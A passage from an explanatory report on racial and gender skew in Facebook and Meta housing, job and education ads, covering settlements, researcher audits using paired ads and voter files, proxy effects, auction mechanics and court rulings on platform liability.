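- Advertisers could not target by ZIP code. A circle around an address or city center needed a radius of at least 15 miles.
- Age and gender options disappeared.
- Facebook removed other categories if their names described a protected group or seemed related to one. Advertisers could use the remaining categories only to include people, never to exclude them.
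- The lookalike tool could no longer consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school, ZIP code or membership of Facebook groups.

Facebook also agreed to create a page where anyone could search all current housing ads, including those aimed at other people. The page lets people find homes they would otherwise never have heard of, and so couldn't have complained about, but only if they think to look. The plaintiffs also won permission to test the ad system themselves, according to the parties' joint *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019).

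A circle with a 15-mile radius covers about 707 square miles, more than twice the land area of New York City, so the landlord in the hypothetical city of North and South could no longer advertise in North alone. The rule helps only where segregated neighborhoods are fairly close together. Around a building in a distant, mostly white suburb, a 15-mile circle might still be mostly white. The settlement let the parties change the radius for housing ads if evidence showed that it did nothing to address segregation.

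The rule for other categories depended on their names, which don't reliably show whom a category covers. Zang tested this using lists of North Carolina voters, whose public registration records include race, and Facebook's estimates of how many people on each list fit a category. In January 2020, "African American (US)" covered 43 percent of the Black voters on Facebook and 39 percent of the white voters, so it barely distinguished the two groups. Facebook retired it that August. In January 2021, the milder-sounding interest "African-American Culture" covered 37 percent of Black voters and only 8 percent of white voters, which made it a far better proxy for race. Facebook kept both out of the portal for housing, job and credit ads, but a reviewer who relied on names would miss an equally predictive category whose name didn't suggest race.

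### The audit of Special Ad Audiences

Facebook named its rebuilt lookalike tool Special Ad Audiences, and advertisers used it the same way as the old one. It no longer had the forbidden profile fields, but the settlement let it use region, profession, field of study and most online behavior, including people's activity with ads, apps and pages.

The old tool remained available for ordinary ads, so researchers could feed the same source list into the old and new tools and compare the results. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, did this with lists drawn from public voter records. To study gender, they made lists of 10,000 New York voters with different proportions of men, from none to all. They built both kinds of audience from each list and showed both the same bland ad for Google's search engine. They didn't use a real housing ad because Facebook's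 software would have detected it and blocked it from using the old tool. Facebook reports the gender and age of the people who see an ad, so the researchers could measure the makeup of the audience each ad reached.

When the source list was all women, women made up 96.1 percent of the people who saw the ad through the old lookalike tool and 91.2 percent of those who saw it through Special Ad Audiences. When the list was all men, men made up over 99 percent with the old tool and over 95 percent with Special Ad Audiences. A list that was half men produced a lookalike audience of about 70 percent men, so something else also skewed the audience toward men, perhaps the delivery system or competition from other advertisers. That would affect both tools equally, so it shouldn't distort the comparison.

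The results for age were more mixed. When the source list contained people aged 18 to 24, about 88 percent of the people reached were in the same age group, whether or not the tool used age as an input. When the list contained people 65 and over, removing age from the inputs reduced the share in that group from 66.4 percent to 48.5 percent, still almost half the audience.

Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers worked it out from overlaps. They made source lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters from North Carolina, plus two separate reference lists of 900,000 voters, one for each race. They then looked at Facebook's estimate of how many people an ad could reach in a day. In one example, the estimate for a lookalike audience was 397,000, and it fell to 360,000 when they excluded the white reference list. The two therefore had 37,000 people in common. The white reference list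 had an estimated reach of 81,000 on its own, so the lookalike audience contained about 46 percent of it. The main results were:

| Source list | Tool | Share of Black reference list in the audience | Share of white reference list in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
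| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The researchers repeated the exercise with other randomly chosen lists. They found no statistically significant difference between the tools for white source lists, but for Black source lists, Special Ad Audiences were slightly more skewed than the audiences they replaced. They call the findings on race suggestive because they could identify the race only of North Carolina voters on their lists. The smallest audience either tool could build in the United States had 2.3 million people, most of whom were probably from other states.

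Zang ran a similar test in January 2020 and January 2021 with lists of a million Black and a million white voters, so a tool that ignored race would have drawn equally on both. Special Ad Audiences built from Black voters drew 83 percent of their overlap with the two lists from the Black list in 2020 and 76 percent in 2021, while those built from white voters drew 83 and 81 percent from the white list. But a Special Ad Audience built from Asian voters in 2021 drew 36 percent of its overlap from the Asian list, close to the 33 percent expected without skew, compared with 68 percent for an ordinary lookalike audience. Results for Hispanic voters varied from test to test. Zang could not explain these differences from outside the company.

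A source list made up entirely of one race or sex is extreme, and a real company's customers or employees have other things in common. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore also took the role of an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using Facebook as the example. They generated 12 million possible "@fb.com" addresses, of which Facebook matched 11,000 to accounts, and built a Special Ad audience from them. When they showed this audience a generic job ad, 88 percent of the people it reached were men, compared with 54 percent for an audience built from random phone numbers. Facebook's workforce was 63 percent men, so the audience appeared more heavily male than the staff it was modeled on. This was a single experiment, and the generated addresses had only two to five letters before the "@", so the employees behind them may not have been typical.

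### How a model recovers a trait it was never given

Sapiezynski and colleagues believed that Facebook had removed the inputs as agreed in the settlement and that the skew returned through the remaining inputs. This can happen without a close proxy, such as ZIP code for race, because many weak proxies can combine into a strong one.

Suppose a platform has equal numbers of women and men, and 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men follow each of 25 pages. Guessing a user's sex from one page is right 60 percent of the time. Guessing "woman" for users who follow at least 13 of the 25, and "man" for the rest, is right about 85 percent of the time if follows are independent within each sex. With 101 such pages, the figure is about 98 percent. Real tastes overlap, so the same accuracy would take more pages, but a large platform has thousands of features to draw on.

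A lookalike tool can sort people by sex without guessing anyone's sex. It looks for traits that distinguish the people on the source list from everyone else. If they are all women, those traits are largely the pages women tend to follow, so ranking other users by similarity to the list comes close to ranking them by how likely they are to be women. The same applies to race. Zang cites research showing that racial groups tend to visit different websites and use different devices. Friendships may reveal race more clearly, since on average 91 percent of a white American's social network is white and 83 percent of a Black American's is Black. The settlement's list of forbidden inputs did not mention friendships, and outsiders don't know whether the tool used them.

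Removing every correlated feature would leave the software with very little to judge similarity by. A rule that barred only close proxies would be easier to follow, but it would miss the 25 pages, none of which is a close proxy. HUD proposed something similar in August 2019. Under the proposal, a company accused of disparate impact could defeat the claim by showing that its model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk, and that its inputs were not close proxies for protected traits. Sapiezynski and colleagues argued from their results that this approach was flawed.

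### What restricting inputs achieves

Restricting inputs blocks the simplest kind of deliberate exclusion. In 2016, a landlord who wanted no Black tenants could, with a few clicks, hide an ad from most of the people Facebook had labeled African American. The new portal doesn't have that option. An advertiser can still get a similar result by uploading a skewed source list. When Zang used a list of white voters from ZIP codes that were more than 90 percent white, 91 percent of the resulting Special Ad audience's overlap in 2021 was white. But this takes effort, and the list could later be evidence of intent.

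The restrictions apply only if the ad goes through the portal. The Markup's *Does Facebook Still Sell Discriminatory Ads* (2020) notes that Facebook relies partly on advertisers to declare housing, job and credit ads. Facebook also uses software to look for undeclared ones, and the settlement's definitions account for the software missing some of these ads and flagging others by mistake. After Facebook removed sensitive categories from its menus, major political advertisers in 2022 used proxies for them, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024). Housing law doesn't cover political ads, but landlords have the same incentive to look for proxies.

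The restrictions do much less for advertisers who don't want to discriminate, and these advertisers may wrongly assume that an approved tool is safe. Dolese Bros., which was happy to hire drivers of either sex, advertised on Facebook after the settlement. ProPublica reported in *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers* that more than 20,000 people saw the ad and 87 percent of them were men. That figure alone doesn't show what caused the skew, because delivery can skew an audience even when the targeting is neutral.

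A company also can't tell whether removing a trait has worked unless it can measure that trait in the results. Sapiezynski and colleagues needed voter records to measure race. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) suggested that it might be appropriate to remove both lookalike tools from housing, job and credit ads, and to stop optimizing the delivery of those ads, until someone found a better solution.

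Meta, Facebook's parent company, took the first of these steps as part of its 2022 settlement with the federal government. Advertisers could not create new Special Ad Audiences in its main ad-buying tool after August 25, 2022, and Meta said that on October 12 it would start pausing ads that still used them. Meta (2022) called Special Ad Audiences "an early way to address concerns" and said it would turn to newer methods of improving fairness.

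## How outsiders measure skew in ad delivery

Dolese Bros. could see that men made up 87 percent of the people shown its ad for drivers, but it couldn't see why. More men may have been online, or other advertisers may have outbid Dolese for women's attention. Facebook's software may also have predicted that men were more likely to click. To tell these causes apart, outside researchers buy several ads of their own, run them under identical conditions and compare who sees each one.

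### The auction behind each ad

The highest bid doesn't always win the auction that Facebook holds for each ad space. According to Facebook documentation quoted by Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, the winner is the ad with the highest "total value", which combines the bid, the estimated action rate, and the ad's quality and relevance. Dotidot's *Meta Ads auction*, a guide for advertisers, gives the rough formula:

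total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. In the 2019 documentation, the judgment about the individual user was part of the quality term instead. Either way, a prediction about the user affects whether they see the ad.

Suppose a landlord bids $2 per click on a rental ad with a quality score of 0.005, and the best rival ad has a total value of 0.028. If a user's estimated action rate is 1.5 percent, the landlord's ad is worth 2 × 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.035 and wins. If the next user's rate is 0.9 percent, the ad is worth 0.023 and loses. A difference of 0.6 percentage points in the estimated rate determines which user sees the ad.

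This all-or-nothing result can turn a modest difference between groups into a large one. The landlord's ad wins whenever the predicted click rate is above 1.15 percent. Suppose the predictions for each of two groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and average 1.3 percent for the first group and 1.0 percent for the second. The ad then wins 69 percent of the auctions for users in the first group and 31 percent in the second. The first group's average predicted click rate is 1.3 times the second's, but its members are more than twice as likely to see the ad.

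### When women cost more to reach

Skew can also come from what other advertisers pay. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a Facebook ad about careers in science, technology, engineering and math across 191 countries. They targeted men and women equally, but over 20 percent more men than women saw the ad.

Lambrecht and Tucker found that women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, which is evidence against the idea that Facebook's algorithm had learned women weren't interested. A shortage of women on the platform didn't explain why fewer of them saw the ad either, and the gap was unrelated to a country's level of female education, women's participation in the workforce or general gender inequality.

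Price fit the evidence better. In data that Lambrecht and Tucker collected separately, advertisers paid more on average to reach women than men, and the difference was especially large in the age group where the career ad had its widest gap. Retailers have a reason to pay more to reach women, because women control much of household spending. At one online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were also more likely to buy something than men who did.

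Suppose a retailer's bids raise the best rival ad's score in the landlord's auction to 0.040 for women but leave it at 0.028 for men. A man with a predicted click rate of 1.5 percent sees the landlord's ad, because its score of 0.035 is higher than 0.028. A woman with a predicted rate of 1.7 percent doesn't see it, even though she is more likely to click, because its score of 0.039 is lower than 0.040.

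Lambrecht and Tucker tried to fix this by running separate campaigns for men and women and spending more on the women's campaign, but Facebook rejected the ad because federal law does not allow an employment ad aimed at only one gender. They also doubted that publishing the algorithm's code would help, since it would probably show only that the algorithm keeps advertisers' costs down.

The field test gave only indirect evidence for the price explanation, because it did not vary spending in a controlled way. Ali and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by running identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55 percent of the audience at very low budgets and under 45 percent at high ones. An advertiser with a small budget can therefore reach fewer women than men without meaning to. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this effect "competitive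 spillovers" and distinguishes it from "optimization for relevance", in which the platform's own predictions create the skew.

### Two ads, one audience

Ali and colleagues developed the paired-ads method to separate the effect of the predictions from that of the prices. An auditor runs two or more ads at the same time, with the same budget and eligible audience, and changes only the content. If women are expensive to reach that afternoon, or more men are online, that affects both ads. The auditor therefore compares the audiences with each other rather than with an even split.

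Paired ads show whether the platform sends different content to different groups. They can't show how the platform treated any one user because, unlike a paired test of a landlord, they keep the same people and change the ad.

The first comparison used one ad about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics, neither targeted to men or women. On average, the bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75 percent men, and the cosmetics ad's was over 90 percent women. The share of men differed by more than 65 percentage points, compared with roughly 10 points in the budget experiment, so price alone could not account for the gap.

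The researchers then reduced the ads to a website link and restored the other parts one at a time. With only the link, the audience was 48 percent men for the bodybuilding ad and 40 percent for the cosmetics ad. Adding text or a headline made little difference, but adding the image brought back nearly all of the skew.

Two results suggest that the skew did not come from Facebook learning from users' early reactions to the image, such as clicks from the first men to see the bodybuilder. The skew appeared as soon as the ads began to run. When the researchers swapped the images after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

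The strongest evidence came from images people could not see. The researchers chose five pictures they expected to appeal mainly to men and five they expected to appeal mainly to women, then made copies that were 98 percent transparent. On a white background, the copies looked blank, but software could still read the original data in the image files. The researchers ran the visible and invisible versions alongside truly blank images, all with the same text.

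Among all U.S. users, ads with the invisible "male" images reached audiences that were about 58 percent men, compared with 44 percent for the invisible "female" images. In an experiment limited to accounts matched to random phone numbers, those shares were 43 and 39 percent. In both experiments, the researchers could not distinguish the results for the invisible images from those for the visible originals. Users could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have analyzed the images and used the result to choose the audience. The experiments don't show how the software classified the images.

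### Using voter files to identify race

Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report their location, so Ali and colleagues used location as a proxy for race. They uploaded a list drawn from North Carolina's voter records, with white voters from the Raleigh-Durham and Wilmington media markets and Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other markets. A viewer reported in Raleigh was almost certainly a white voter from the list, and a viewer reported in Charlotte was almost certainly a Black voter from it.

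With only one such list, a regional difference could look like a racial one. People in Charlotte might care more about luxury rentals than people in Wilmington, whatever their race. Auditors therefore make a second list with the regions reversed, so that the Charlotte voters are white and the Raleigh voters are Black. If an ad goes mostly to Charlotte both times, the cause is probably regional. If it goes mostly to Black voters both times, region can't explain the skew.

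The method has gaps. About 10 percent of each ad's audience was outside the chosen regions, perhaps because people had moved or were traveling, and the researchers could not assign those people a race. Only a few states publish voters' race. The North Carolina audits compare only Black and white voters and leave out anyone who isn't registered to vote or whose record doesn't match an account.

### The job and housing ads

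In March 2019, Facebook responded to HUD's charge by saying the agency had no evidence that Facebook's ad delivery discriminated. Ali and colleagues published their results the following month. Unlike ProPublica's reporters, the researchers let their ads run. The ads linked to real jobs and homes, and the whole study cost more than $8,500.

Researchers advertised 11 kinds of job to the same group of North Carolina voters. Each job's ad had five versions. Four pictured a person, each with a different combination of race and sex, and the fifth pictured nobody. The audience for the lumber job ads was 90 percent men and 72 percent white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85 percent women, and the audience for taxi job ads was 75 percent Black. The audience for janitor ads was more than 65 percent women and more than 75 percent Black.

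The housing ads were for cheap or luxury homes, either for rent or for sale. The audience for the luxury rental ads was an estimated 27 percent white, compared with 49 percent for the ads for cheap houses for sale. The researchers found little difference by sex.

The evidence of skew is the difference of about 22 percentage points in the share of Black users reached by two housing ads that had the same eligible audience. An audience that was more than 70 percent Black is not proof by itself, even though the researchers had built the eligible audience to be half Black and half white. A generic comparison ad that linked to Google's home page and ran at the same time reached a similar share of Black users, perhaps because more of the Black voters on the list had Facebook accounts or because they used Facebook more that day.

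The researchers did not identify which features of the housing ads caused the difference. They stressed that their results apply only to the ads they ran, since another landlord's luxury rental ad might reach a different audience. But they did show that an advertiser who targets everyone can't expect to reach everyone, contrary to a common assumption.

### Deciding whether a difference is real

Suppose two job ads run side by side and get 3,000 impressions each. Women account for 54 percent of the first ad's impressions and 46 percent of the second's. McNemar's test, used for matched human testers, won't work here because it requires the result for each matched pair, and the platform reports only totals. Auditors use a z-test for two proportions instead:

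z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are women's shares of the two ads' impressions, p is their share of all the impressions combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of impressions. The denominator estimates how much the gap would typically vary by chance. In this case:

z = 0.08 ÷ √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/3,000 + 1/3,000)] = 0.08 ÷ 0.0129 = 6.2

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the two ads had the same chance of reaching women, a gap large enough to produce a z of at least 6.2 would occur less than once in a billion tries. With only 300 impressions each, the same 8-point gap would give a z of 1.96, right at the threshold. With 300,000 impressions each, a gap of half a point would easily be significant, though it might matter very little to job seekers.

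The calculation assumes that each impression is independent, but one user may see an ad several times. If the 3,000 impressions went to 1,000 people who each saw the ad three times, the test should count people rather than impressions, and z falls to 3.6. Ali and colleagues avoided this by using reach, the number of different people who saw the ad. Reach doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the same person may see both ads, and only the platform knows how often that happens.

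Testing many pairs also raises the chance of a false alarm. Ali and colleagues had 11 job types, which made 55 comparisons possible for sex and 55 for race, so they lowered the significance threshold for each comparison from 1 percent to about 0.02 percent. Most of the differences remained significant.

### When auditors have to guess race

Where voter files don't list race, auditors can estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and home area. For each race, the auditor takes the share of people with that surname who belong to the race and multiplies it by the share of that race's national population living in the area. The auditor then scales the results to add up to 100 percent.

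For example, suppose that 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white. One of them lives in a postal area that is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the figures for each group gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated chance that this person is Black is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 67 percent. If the two area figures were swapped, the estimate would be 18 percent. The method thus relies on residential segregation, which also makes a postal code a proxy for race.

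To build an audience, auditors have to turn these probabilities into labels, often by assigning each person any race with a probability above 50 percent. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) checked this rule on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. About 47 percent of the people BISG labeled Black were white, and another 3 percent were neither Black nor white. Of those it labeled white, about 14 percent were Black.

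These errors make skew look smaller than it is. Suppose an ad reaches 8 percent of the eligible Black users and 12 percent of everyone else, while the ad it is compared with reaches 10 percent of both groups. An auditor who knew everyone's race and targeted 10,000 Black and 10,000 white users would find that Black users made up 40 percent of the first ad's audience and 50 percent of the second's, a gap of 10 points.

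An auditor who relies on BISG targets 10,000 people labeled Black, of whom about 5,000 are Black, and 10,000 labeled white, of whom about 1,400 are Black. The first ad reaches 400 + 600 = 1,000 people in the group labeled Black and 112 + 1,032 = 1,144 in the group labeled white. People labeled Black make up 46.6 percent of that audience, and the gap shrinks to 3.4 points. If the auditor could afford to target only 3,000 people from each group, z would fall from about 3.5 with true race to about 1.2 with BISG, and the auditor would find no significant skew.

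Imana and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this kind of error always reduces the measured skew and never creates skew where there is none. A clear finding of skew in a BISG audit is therefore stronger evidence than a finding of no skew. Auditors can reduce the errors by requiring a higher probability before assigning a label. Raising the cutoff from 50 to 70 percent reduced the share of white people among those labeled Black from 47 to 38 percent, but a higher cutoff also excludes people whose race is less certain from their surname and address.

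The researchers also proposed a correction that lets an auditor who knows the error rates calculate the true skew from the two totals. In the example, 5,000 Black users and 5,000 others produced 1,000 views, while 1,400 Black users and 8,600 others produced 1,144. Only one pair of rates fits both totals, 8 percent for Black users and 12 percent for the others. In simulations, the correction detected skew that the uncorrected test missed, especially when audiences were small.

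The researchers have not yet tested the correction on real ads, and it requires accurate error rates for the population in the audit. Their proof also assumes that delivery depends on people's true race, or on behavior that closely follows it. If the platform instead relied heavily on users' neighborhoods, it might treat white people in mostly Black areas like their Black neighbors. BISG might also mislabel these people as Black, in which case it could overstate the skew by race.

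### Jobs that need the same qualifications

If two paired ads produce a z of 6.2, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the paired design rules out targeting, timing and rival bids, so something in the ads must have skewed delivery. The result doesn't show whether the software relied on the image, the link, past clicks or the behavior of similar users, nor does it prove that anyone broke the law. Federal employment law allows some preferences based on qualifications, so a platform could argue that it showed the lumber ads to men because more men had relevant experience.

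Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, addressed that argument by pairing ads for jobs that had similar requirements but were at employers with very different workforces. They ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, using a different audience each time.

| Job | Employer expected to attract men (women's share) | Employer expected to attract women (women's share) | Facebook runs with significant skew | LinkedIn runs with significant skew |
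|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%) | Instacart (over 50%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% across car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewelry stores) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the skew matched the gender makeup of the existing workforces every time. For example, women made up a higher share of the audience for the Netflix ad than for the Nvidia ad. A person qualified to deliver pizza is about as qualified to deliver groceries, so differences in qualifications can't easily explain the results.

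LinkedIn's results look much better than Facebook's, but they are less conclusive. LinkedIn doesn't report users' sex, so the researchers used the voter-file method, with men from one set of counties and women from another. LinkedIn also hides the location of users in any county where two or fewer people saw the ad, which left 31 to 44 percent of impressions without a known sex in the runs the researchers broke down. The sales ads had only about 350 to 520 impressions each. With 450 impressions per ad, a gap has to be about 6.5 points to be significant, so the test could have missed a smaller skew. The one positive result was barely significant, and nine tests at the 5 percent level have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm if they are independent.

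An advertiser's instructions could also contribute to the skew. The researchers had asked both platforms to find people likely to apply, so they repeated the Facebook ads with the goal of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each job still showed significant skew. Facebook's system therefore skewed delivery by sex even when the advertiser hadn't asked for likely applicants.

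The method controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on an Instacart ad, perhaps because they know other women who work there, and the platform may have learned this from their past behavior. Facebook could call the resulting skew relevance. Whether or not the prediction is accurate for the group, it has the same effect on someone who would have applied for the job but never saw the ad.

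### Paired ads for colleges

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied the same idea to race. For-profit colleges have recruited heavily among racial minorities, and Black students make up 25 percent of their enrollment, compared with 14 percent at public colleges. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online degrees and admitted roughly half or more of their applicants. One pair was Strayer University, where 79 percent of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7 percent are.

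Researchers ran paired ads for a for-profit college and a public college on Meta's platform between April 2023 and April 2024, using North Carolina voter lists with 15,000 Black and 15,000 white people. The first ads had nearly identical wording and showed only a campus or a logo. Each pair ran twice, the second time with the Black and white users' regions swapped. In all six runs, the for-profit college's ad reached a higher share of Black users than the public college's ad, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

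The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' own advertising. The for-profit colleges' ads more often showed Black students, and the public colleges' ads more often showed white students. The skew grew for every pair of colleges. For Strayer and Colorado State, the gap was 7 points in one run with plain ads and 11 points in one run with the colleges' pictures. The advertiser chooses the picture, so it shares responsibility for the added skew, but the plain ads had produced a gap without such a picture.

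A third set of ads promoted DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their recruiting or marketing. Black users made up a larger share of the audience for all three ads than for the public colleges' ads, and two of the differences were statistically significant. In one comparison, they made up 52 percent of the audience for DeVry's ad and 44 percent for Colorado State's.

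In housing and employment, the usual concern is that a group misses an opportunity. In this study, the harm could come from seeing an ad more often, because researchers have linked for-profit colleges to higher loan default rates and lower earnings. An auditor therefore must decide whether an ad offers a benefit or poses a risk before judging which group the skew hurts.

The college pairs can't rule out every other influence. Users may recognize one college's name or know its graduates, and either could affect how relevant the platform expects the ad to be. Imana and colleagues tried to limit this by avoiding elite colleges and using large random samples of voters. Their results also concern education ads, which Meta's special rules don't cover. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested Meta's later remedy for skewed delivery, which applies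 to housing, job and credit ads but not to education ads. A civil rights group has since sued Meta over how it delivers college ads.

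## Who is legally responsible when an algorithm chooses the audience

In Ali and colleagues' experiments, housing ads reached skewed audiences even though the buyers had targeted Black and white users equally. A landlord whose ad is delivered this way has not chosen anyone by race, and Facebook has not written the ad, so each can blame the other. Since 2019, American agencies and courts have been working out whether a platform is liable for the audience its software picks. Most results so far are settlements or early rulings on what a plaintiff may try to prove.

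### From HUD's charge to the Justice Department's complaint

HUD opened its own case against Facebook in August 2018 and issued a formal charge on March 28, 2019. Much of the charge concerned the tools Facebook gave advertisers, including a map that let them exclude an area by drawing a line around it. HUD also alleged that Facebook's delivery system could keep an ad from reaching a diverse audience even when the advertiser wanted one, because the system prioritized users based on how likely they were predicted to respond.

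A HUD charge goes to an administrative law judge unless one side moves the case to federal court, where the Justice Department takes over. The department sued Meta in New York on June 21, 2022. It attacked three parts of the advertising system:

- Trait-based targeting: Meta offered housing advertisers categories tied to protected traits. The advertiser made the choice, but Meta had written the menu.
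- Lookalike targeting: Meta's software considered protected traits when it looked for users similar to those on an advertiser's list. This theory covered both the original lookalike tool and Special Ad Audiences.
- Delivery: Meta's software relied partly on protected traits to decide which eligible users saw an ad. The advertiser had no part in that decision.

The department alleged both disparate treatment, because Meta had classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied on them, and disparate impact, because the algorithms affected groups differently. The distinction matters most for ad delivery. If Meta's engineers made race an input, a plaintiff can allege intentional discrimination even if nobody at the company disliked Black renters. If the software only learned from clicks, the plaintiff probably has to prove disparate impact under its three-step test. Meta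 would answer that showing people relevant ads is a legitimate interest, and the plaintiff would have to propose a less discriminatory way to do that.

The parties announced a settlement on the day of the complaint, and the court approved it on June 27. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. That was roughly half a minute of Meta's 2021 revenue, which totaled about $118 billion.

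The more important terms required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and barred it from offering housing advertisers any targeting options that directly described or related to protected traits. Meta also had to build a new system to reduce the racial and other disparities that personalization caused in the delivery of housing ads. If the department had found that system inadequate, the settlement would have ended and the lawsuit would have resumed. The court kept oversight of the agreement until June 27, 2026.

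The final judgment came six days after the complaint, and no court ruled on the merits. Like the 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, the agreement left open whether ad delivery can violate the Act. It bound only Meta, so another platform accused of the same conduct could contest all three theories.

### Whose conduct is delivery?

A platform's first defense is usually Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, which shields online services from liability for other people's content. Its main clause bars courts from treating a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. But the statute counts anyone who helps create or develop content as a provider of that content, so a website can share responsibility for something a user posted.

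Suppose a newspaper prints a lawful rental ad written by a landlord, but sends its delivery trucks on a route that skips the Black neighborhoods. Plaintiffs say platforms likewise choose who sees an ad, and that their suit challenges that choice rather than the ad's content. Platforms reply that deciding what to show to whom is what a publisher does, so the claim still treats them as publishers of someone else's ad.

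The leading housing precedent is *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com* (2008), decided by the federal appeals court for the western states. People looking for a room on the site had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and the site used the answers to decide which listings they could find. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the questions or the filtered search, because the company had contributed to what was allegedly unlawful about them. Section 230 did protect the site for what users wrote in an open comments box. The site won the case in 2012, when the same court held that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover a person's choice of roommate.

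The reasoning fits trait-based targeting well, since Facebook wrote the categories just as Roommates.com wrote the questions. In *Vargas v. Facebook*, Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York, alleged that she and a white friend searched Facebook for housing with the same criteria, and that the friend saw more ads in the areas Vargas preferred. This was in effect a small paired test. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but the appeals court revived it in 2023 because Vargas had plausibly alleged that Facebook helped develop the content by building the tools advertisers used to exclude people. The decision is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later panels, and it deals more with targeting than with delivery.

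A California state appeals court went further in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023). Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman, alleged that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. She sued under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bars businesses from discriminating. The court let the case proceed and refused to treat Facebook's delivery algorithm as a neutral tool, because she alleged that it used age and gender to decide who saw the ads.

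In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, the plaintiff challenges only Meta's delivery of ads and does not accuse any advertiser. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, alleges in its *Complaint* (2025) that Meta steers for-profit college ads toward Black users and public college ads toward white users. Imana and colleagues had measured the same pattern with paired ads. The Center relies on two local laws, one against discrimination by businesses that serve the public and one that protects consumers. It also alleges that Meta deceives users by telling them its system picks relevant ads without disclosing that race plays a part.

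Judge Yvonne Williams refused to dismiss the case in July 2025. In the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, she reasoned that the group blamed Meta for its own steering, not for anything the colleges had written. That steering depended on the colleges' ads, but Williams followed an earlier ruling in her court that this kind of connection is not enough for immunity. She also rejected Meta's argument that the dispute fell under a clause about discriminatory statements in ads, because the group objected to how the ads were distributed, not to their wording.

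Williams described the alleged conduct as "archetypal" discrimination, but at that stage she had to accept the group's factual claims as true. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, overstates the ruling by writing that the court held the conduct to be "archetypal" discrimination. Williams ordered Meta to answer the complaint by August 14, 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed the case as ongoing that year, and the group still had to prove that Meta's system works as alleged.

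Other courts give platforms more protection. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had fed the killer racist material. The federal appeals court in Virginia held that Section 230 barred her suit because arranging and recommending posts is part of publishing them. The appeals court in Philadelphia had taken nearly the opposite view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), treating a platform's recommendations as the platform's own speech. The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), which also concerned recommendation algorithms, without interpreting Section 230.

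A housing plaintiff can distinguish the Charleston case, in which the pastor's daughter sued over the effect of what the posts said. A renter who never sees an ad has no complaint about its contents, and would have been better off if the platform had shown it to her. But a court that treats every decision about who sees what as publishing may reject the distinction.

### Suing over an ad nobody showed you

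A plaintiff must also show a personal injury to sue in federal court. In *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management* (2025), a woman sued apartment companies that had allegedly kept their Facebook ads from people over 50. The appeals court in Virginia held that belonging to the excluded group was not a personal injury in itself. Vargas had a better case on this point because she had searched for housing and could describe what her friend saw.

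The Equal Rights Center avoided the problem by suing in a local court. The District of Columbia's consumer law lets a public interest organization sue on behalf of a class of consumers, and Williams accepted Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District as the class. No member of the class had to come forward and prove that she had missed a particular ad. This route is valuable to testing groups because in 2024 the Supreme Court narrowed their right to sue in federal court.

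### Two European rulings on job ads

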